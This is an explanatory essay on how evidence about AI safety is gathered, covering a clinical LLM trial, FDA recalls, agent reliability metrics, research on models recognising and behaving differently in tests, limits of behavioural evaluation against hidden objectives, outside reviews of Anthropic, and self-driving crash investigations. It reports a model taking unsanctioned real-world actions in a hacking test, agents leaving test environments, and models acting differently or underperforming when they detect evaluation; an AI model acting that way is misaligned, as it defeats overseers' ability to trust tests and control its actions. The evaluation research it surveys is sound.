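A language model's answer can also vary between runs. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials of generative AI to measure patients' outcomes.

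Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide much of the primary care. Agweyu and colleagues studied a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read an officer's notes as they were typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The developers limited variation in its output by using a low temperature (0.1) and fixing the instructions, the definitions of the three colours and the output format. Agweyu and colleagues give no figure for how often the signal would still change if the model read the same notes again.

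A randomised trial doesn't need that figure to measure the average effect. Each patient's care involved whatever the model produced that day, so the results already include good and bad runs in their natural proportions. But the average can hide a rare, dangerous answer, so Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal. They rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so.

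The officers could ignore bad advice, but they did not judge the advice very reliably. They followed it fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified. Since more than 90% of the advice was sound, the officers' most common mistake was probably disregarding good advice.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and receiving the wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the researchers randomised 103 officers, not the patients, and randomising so few people balances the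 groups less well than randomising 106,000 women. At one clinic, 329 patients saw officers with AI and only 24 saw officers without it.

Patients of the same officer are also not independent, as with repeated runs of one driving scenario. The researchers planned for a design effect of 1.5, which makes their 9,347 patients equivalent to about 6,200 independent ones. That was enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a small improvement. They estimate that comparing rare serious events would require more than 100,000 patients.

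The AI improved the officers' notes, and experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A study that measured only these outcomes would have looked like a clear success. Agweyu and colleagues say their result applies to one version of the model and expect newer versions to do better, which is plausible but would require new tests.

### Recalls of cleared devices

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a prospective study. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these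 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices whose summaries did report it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 8% of those without it would be. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a later cohort study, also found that missing information about clinical studies was among the strongest predictors of a recall.

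This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because nobody assigned it at random. Careful companies may both run more studies and build better devices. A manufacturer may also have done a study that the public summary leaves out. And a recall can't happen until somebody notices a fault, so a popular device is more likely to be recalled than an unused one. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Among recalled devices, those with prospective studies had about as many recalls each (2.0) as those tested only on stored data (1.9). The study therefore supports doing some clinical validation but provides little evidence about which kind is best.

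### Planned updates and monitoring

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device may have to apply to the FDA again, which is awkward for software that improves every few months. The FDA addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, on which it issued final guidance in August 2025. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) explains that the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the company can make the planned changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes outside the plan still require a new application.

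This is a sensible compromise between discarding the earlier evidence and carrying all of it over. The protection it gives depends on the tests in the plan. If a company promises only that the AUC on stored images will not fall, Transpara 2.1 would pass easily, and nobody would have to examine the cancers that no longer get the top score. A stricter plan could require the company to examine every such case and to follow the first patients after the update.

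Such plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model better than a clinic that rents one from OpenAI. The FDA has not yet settled on an approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess devices that use it before and after they reach the market (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency had received hundreds of comments by November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

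Monitoring is also at an early stage. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform in hospitals, and it commissioned a system to do so in December 2026 (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Such a system can easily count alerts or detect that a hospital is using a new scanner. Counting errors is harder because it requires data on which patients were really ill. For a missed breast cancer, that information may arrive two years later, after the hospital has replaced the software.

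## Evaluations of language models and agents

The Kenyan trial measured a language model's average effect on patients, but not how much its advice varied between runs. Developers can easily measure this variation by giving a model or agent the same task many times. Some language models can recognise a test and may then behave differently from how they behave in use, which is a harder problem.

### Success once and success every time

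Suppose an agent that handles refunds for an online shop succeeds in 90% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the chance that it succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. Testers write the chance of succeeding in all of k runs as pass^k, and in at least one of them as pass@k.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits tasks where somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as programmers do when they run an agent's code. It also suits tests for dangerous abilities, since a hacker needs only one attack that works. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because each refund has to be right the first time.

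An average score doesn't determine either figure, because some tasks are harder than others. The three agents in the table all average 90%.

| How the agent reaches 90% | At least one success in eight runs of a task | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| It completes every task in 90% of runs | Almost 100% | 43% |
| It always completes 80% of tasks, and completes the rest half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
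| It always completes 90% of tasks, and never the rest | 90% | 90% |

Real agents usually fall between the top and bottom rows. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between runs of the same task. At those correlations, an agent that averages 90% would succeed in all eight runs about 67% to 84% of the time, if the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, which is a common assumption. Weaker agents do much worse. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but fewer than 25% on all eight tries. If the runs had been independent, it would have solved about 2% on all eight.

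Testers can easily overestimate pass^k. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, it is tempting to report 0.9⁸. But if the true success rate is 90%, estimates made this way from ten runs will average 55%, not 43%. An unbiased method takes every possible choice of k runs from the n that testers carried out, and counts the share without a failure. With c successes, this share is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

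where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 20%. That looks harsh for a single task, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

Scores also need error bars. On 200 tasks, each run once, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a second agent scores 87%, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the agents task by task can be more informative. If the first agent solved every task the second did and six more, equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. As with driving scenarios, running the same 200 tasks again would usually help less than adding new ones.

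An agent's apparent ability also depends on how reliable it has to be. In March 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person nearly an hour. For an 80% chance, the task had to be one that takes a person only about 15 minutes. Newer models can complete far longer tasks, but users who need 99% reliability still have to give them shorter tasks than the 50% estimates suggest.

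Repeated runs can also reveal harmful behaviour that a single run would probably miss. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

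That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten runs a 10% chance. The rate is specific to that exercise and its conditions, so it is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves elsewhere. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI also went beyond their test environment in July 2026.

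### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether somebody needed the result or only wanted to grade it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

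The AUC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's series did best, and all three companies have since released stronger models. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had found AUCs of up to 83% overall and 95% for agents' transcripts.

Small choices of method affect these figures. Models respond differently to the same question, and using one fixed set of questions for all of them lowered the AUC by up to 8 points. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts. The results also depended on which model had written the replies. When six models judged real coding sessions, an average of 41% of their answers suggested the session was a test if Claude Opus had written the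 replies, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models.

All of those sessions were real, so models often mistake ordinary work for a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would therefore behave better in much of its ordinary work too. The percentages are probably too high, because asking a model about testing may make it suspect a test. This affects the AUC less, since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But the AUC measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices unprompted. It also depends on models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

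Some models mention tests without prompting, in the reasoning they write before an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this inside six models that anyone can download. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes, for 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the paired activations gives a direction, and a detector called a *linear probe* scores any new prompt by the position of its activations along that direction.

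In every model, the probe's scores at the best layer separated real conversations from the questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 70%. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to those questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the scores hardly predicted which responses would. The probe may partly detect differences in wording and subject between real conversations and test questions. However, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, models mentioned testing more often, so the direction does seem related to tests.

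### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, provides evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Telling them that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models examined. This should have changed little if the models had already assumed they were in a test. The bias could therefore be larger in ordinary use than in a test that models recognise.

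Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This suggests that it behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them, although suppressing those features may have had other effects.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may comply with a harmful request that it treats as an exercise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' internal signals of being in a test changed how often they complied with harmful requests. Weakening the signal raised compliance from 20% to 42% in Qwen3 but lowered it from 36% to 29% in QwQ.

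Other researchers find much weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it mentions being tested. The model may often have settled on its answer before it mentions the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and acting on it, though it examines only one model's behaviour in depth.

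A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it behaves differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (optional notes about the data a program handles) to their code more often in tests than in use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. The models still added type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. The result shows that evaluators can't rule out such a habit by reading a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show how common such habits are, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

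A model that constantly mentions testing is also hard to assess. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because it mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, draw a general conclusion. Imagine one model with no hidden objective, and another that has one but conceals it during every evaluation. Both leave the same record, so the record can't tell us which model we have. In Bayesian terms,

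odds after the tests = odds before × (probability of the record if there is a hidden objective / probability if there is none).

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay the same no matter how many tests the model passes. In Mayo's terms, the tests have no severity against a hidden objective of this kind.

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars like this, with software that detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The argument therefore applies to tests that a system can recognise. Records of real use can still reveal a model that misbehaves often, but they would come too late for one that behaves well until it has a single chance to do great harm.

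The argument also assumes that the second model never mistakes a test for real use, but current models don't recognise tests that well. Suppose a model distinguishes tests from real use with an AUC of 89%, like Claude Opus 4.6, and misbehaves only in the situations that look least like tests. If it misbehaves in one test in 100, it can misbehave in about 28% of real situations (assuming the scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of the same width). About 300 independent tests would probably expose it. A more cautious model that misbehaves in only one test in 1,000 could still misbehave in about 9% of real situations, and testers would need about 3,000 tests for the same chance of exposing it.

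Behavioural tests can therefore expose a model that hides its misbehaviour imperfectly. But this takes more tests as models get better at recognising them, and tests that share the same giveaway are not independent. The oracle must also detect the misbehaviour when it occurs.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has some ability, or to set limits on its bias or its errors under specified changes, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. The difference resembles that between pass@k and pass^k. One success in 100 tries shows that a model can write a working attack, but 100 failures could mean that it can't, that the testers gave it poor instructions, or that it underperformed on purpose.

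Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence of the harder claims. Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 such documents, including voluntary frameworks, and examine seven closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Under all seven, independent evaluators could not get the access needed to check every claim.

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests combined with other evidence. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this works partly because the ways those products fail are fairly well known, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. They think the most advanced AI models do not yet have such limits. Another difference is that a model might behave differently because it is being tested, which a wing cannot do. Evidence that can't rule out a hidden objective may still be very valuable, because a clean record makes it much less likely that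 a model misbehaves openly or hides its misbehaviour badly. Those are mostly the failures that evaluators have found so far.

### Adding evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already give evaluators early access should also supply three kinds of evidence from inside the model. For example, to support the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer would first train a linear probe on the model's activations to detect requests about that subject. It would then alter parts of the network to find which ones the refusals depend on (*activation patching*). Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

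An independent evaluator would repeat all three analyses in a sealed computing environment to keep the developer's weights secret. An outside body would set minimum results in advance, such as an AUC of 95% for the probe, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if the results missed those minimums.

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of its honest ones. But if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 99% would find 99 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

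Researchers also need examples of a property to train a probe for it. They can get a model to lie and record its activations, but they have no examples of an objective that nobody knows about, and a probe trained on staged lies may not respond to such an objective. In another cited experiment, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. The teams differed in their data as well as their tools, so it is hard to tell how much the tools helped.

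Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a probe could give the same result every time without measuring what matters. They hope agreement among the three kinds of evidence will guard against this. Agreement helps, but all three could rest on the same mistaken idea of what to look for, and developers could train models to pass.

The pilot is also narrower than the argument for it, because it accepts only claims that evaluators can check against a set of examples, such as a claim that a model refuses certain requests. It would not test whether a model has a hidden objective. It is feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but only partly for the largest models. It would still be worth trying, because it is voluntary and could find faults that tests miss. Its designers say they would substantially revise their view if internal evidence proved no better than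 good behavioural tests within two or three years.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer that can't settle the question with tests has to rely on other evidence too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It supports the second claim with its tests, but also with experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training and details of how it trained the current models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

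Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

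Limited capability is a reason for confidence in a model, and tests can provide better evidence of it than of the absence of hidden aims. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on models not hiding their abilities.

The terms of these reviews also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on much deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence.

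A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to trust METR for much of this, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's assessment of itself.

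### Treaty-grade verification

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to make such outside checks routine. They propose audits in which independent experts with deep access to confidential information, including training records and staff interviews, verify a developer's safety and security claims. The first of their four levels of assurance is current best practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company tells the auditors. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

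At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which would make verification good enough for a treaty between parties that expect each other to cheat. The INF inspectors came fairly close to this for missiles at declared sites, partly because the treaty gave them rights that the host country could not withdraw when a visit became awkward. AI developers mostly grant access through individual contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of what evaluators find. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and by stopping companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

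Audits of AI systems also go out of date faster than missile counts. The parties to the INF Treaty updated their missile lists every six months, while an accurate AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring and having each finding lapse automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds.

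Even an audit at the fourth level would only rule out deception by the company. The Soviet government knew how many missiles it had, so inspectors only had to check whether it was telling the truth. An AI developer may tell auditors everything it knows and still not know whether its model has a hidden objective.

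## Accident investigations and recalls

Accident investigators work back from a failure to its cause. They compare the system's logs with its design documents to reconstruct what the software registered at each moment and why it responded as it did. An investigation can find the rule, or the missing rule, that led to a death, whereas a fleet record would only count the death towards a rate per million miles. Every other car with the same software may have the same fault.

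Two federal agencies do most of this work on American roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't assign blame. The law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, investigates defects and can press a manufacturer for a recall. A recall for a software defect usually means an update, which the owner may have installed before the recall is announced.

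### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, doing about 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the sequence of events.

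| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and straight along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None, then straight along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

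The software predicted an object's movement partly from its label. It expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane, and unknown objects to stay still. According to *Blind Spot*, it also reset its tracking every time the label changed. So it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as if she had only just appeared. Two successive positions would have shown which way she was going. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres from her and could have stopped in about 40.

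When the software finally predicted a collision, it took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from causing hard braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The system was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. By a rough calculation, braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed of the collision from 39 miles an hour to about 20, a speed most pedestrians survive.

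The basic fault was in Uber's specification, which made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest one. Arizona law forbids crossing where she did, but a car designed only for lawful pedestrians will be unprepared for many of the people on the road. Engineers could have verified Uber's software against its specification without finding this fault, because it was a failure of validation.

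Uber expected its developmental software to fail sometimes, so safety depended on other protections to catch the failures. The company had removed several of them. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had cameras that would have revealed such habits, but it rarely checked the recordings.

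The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's share of the fault therefore looks larger than the phrase "probable cause" suggests, because a company that relies on one person to watch such a machine for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse.

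The drive was itself a test, so why earlier tests had missed the fault is only part of the question. Uber was using a public road to discover what its software could not do, and nobody outside the company had approved the plan because Arizona had no safety-focused application process. The road's history gave no warning either, as no pedestrian had been hurt or killed on that stretch in ten years. However, the central strip had brick paths leading to the kerb and four signs telling people not to cross, which suggests that someone at the city expected people to cross there.

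Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. A better test would use many crossings they had never seen, with people pushing prams or carrying ladders.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and had no operator aboard. It braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

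Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. They reported in January 2024 that the software had registered the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over to clear the lane after a minor side collision, but to stay put after a serious frontal one. The woman's legs were in view of a camera on the car's left side throughout. The system detected them briefly but did not keep tracking them or identify them as a person.

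Pulling over is usually sensible, since a stationary car in a live lane can cause another crash. But the rule did not allow for the possibility, obvious to any driver, that a pedestrian who has just been hit and is out of sight may still be there. The fault lay partly in the system's behaviour, because it misclassified the impact, and partly in the specification, which included no other safeguard for a person under the car.

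Tests can easily miss a failure like this. Many driving scenarios end at the moment of collision, because they test whether the car avoids it. Such a test would have classed the first collision in San Francisco as a failure or, given how little time the car had, as unavoidable. The more avoidable harm came afterwards, when the scenario would already have ended.

The cars also had not driven far enough to make the failure likely to appear. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars that November, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without anyone aboard to take over. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%.

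Cruise's incomplete account to regulators damaged the company more than its software did. The day after the crash, its staff held video calls with several agencies, intending to play the full recording. Many employees, including senior ones, already knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, they did not mention it on the calls and hoped the video would "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted the playback for some officials. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the impact but also left out the dragging.

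California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the staff on the calls had meant to deceive regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following month.

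This was a failure of the organisation, and it is relevant to all the other evidence a company supplies, including crash counts, mileage and descriptions of events. Investigators found out about the dragging because cameras had recorded it and a badly injured woman was in hospital. A company could leave out a near miss with much less chance of being caught.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes each involved a situation the designers had failed to foresee, but stopped school buses are foreseeable. In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus that has stopped for children with its red signals flashing must stop and remain stopped. Learner drivers memorise this rule, which needs hardly any interpretation and is about as good a specification as the law gives a car designer. A violation therefore shows that the car failed to comply with a rule its designers knew.

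In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

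By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while school buses were running. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company refused.

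Waymo explained the cause in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time but had not caused this problem until the predictions changed.

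A count of violations could never explain this sort of fault. The fault also shows why evidence collected before an update may not apply afterwards. Engineers checking the new predictions might reasonably have tested whether they were accurate and whether the cars crashed less, without checking how an older rule elsewhere in the program would use them. To catch the fault, they would have had to rerun the school-bus scenarios and run each one long enough to see whether the car stayed where it was. The recall report does not explain why tests of the August release missed the fault.

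A runtime guard could have prevented this failure. Once the car has recognised a school bus with active signals, a few lines of code could hold it there until the signals stop, whatever the rest of the software outputs. Waymo's update had a similar effect, because it stopped the car from prioritising clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later violations in Austin may have involved cars still running the old version. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

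The violations continued. School Transportation News reports that Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January, and Audacy describes another violation on 25 March. The NTSB had by then begun its own investigation, and its preliminary account of an incident on 12 January gives a quite different cause.

One morning, a Waymo with nobody aboard was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a school bus on a five-lane Austin street. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

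The software acted correctly in this incident until a person overruled it. Neither the November update nor a guard that accepted the worker's answer could have prevented this. The incident also shows that even a very clear law can be hard for a machine to apply. "Remain stopped" is easy to program, but the car must first recognise the bus and its signals. In December Waymo had collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to improve that recognition, which suggests that it saw problems beyond the courtesy rule.

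Waymo's decisions are easier to criticise than its original mistake. Its engineers found the fault in October from a rise in violations, and the company fairly quickly sent out an update outside its normal schedule. But it kept the cars running near schools while the update was unproven, even after further violations. By contrast, when a fault in 2026 could let its cars drive into closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until a remedy was ready, according to NHTSA.

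Waymo answered the criticism partly with its overall record, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company was using its record to excuse an avoidable danger to children. Koopman's argument is stronger. The overall rate is good evidence of the fleet's total risk, but a low total doesn't make it reasonable to leave a known fault in place. Waymo could have paused service near schools for a few hours a day and kept almost all of the benefit.

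Comparing the cars with human drivers around school buses is fairer, and the five other vehicles on 12 January show that people break this law too. But an official at the Austin district told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Because a successful update would correct every Waymo at once, repeated violations after an update are more worrying than the same number by different people.

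### How many is a majority?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a second, a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars, to determine whether the remedy was adequate. It reported that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. No one has reported a collision in any of these incidents.

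Whether "most" shows that the update failed depends on how long NHTSA counted incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the update was complete. If the agency kept counting until it opened the query, about 35 more school weeks followed. If the weekly number of incidents had not changed, about 80% of them would have come after the update.

| Share of incidents after the update | Change in incidents per school week |
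|---|---|
| 60% | 61% fewer |
| 80% | About the same |
| 95% | Nearly five times as many |

The fleet's mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and early 2026, so the change per mile would look better than the change shown in the table. But a failure rate for this rule should be measured per stopped school bus the cars met, rather than per week or per mile. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for that number for each car. Without it, outsiders can tell that violations continued after the update, but not whether the cars became more or less likely to commit one.

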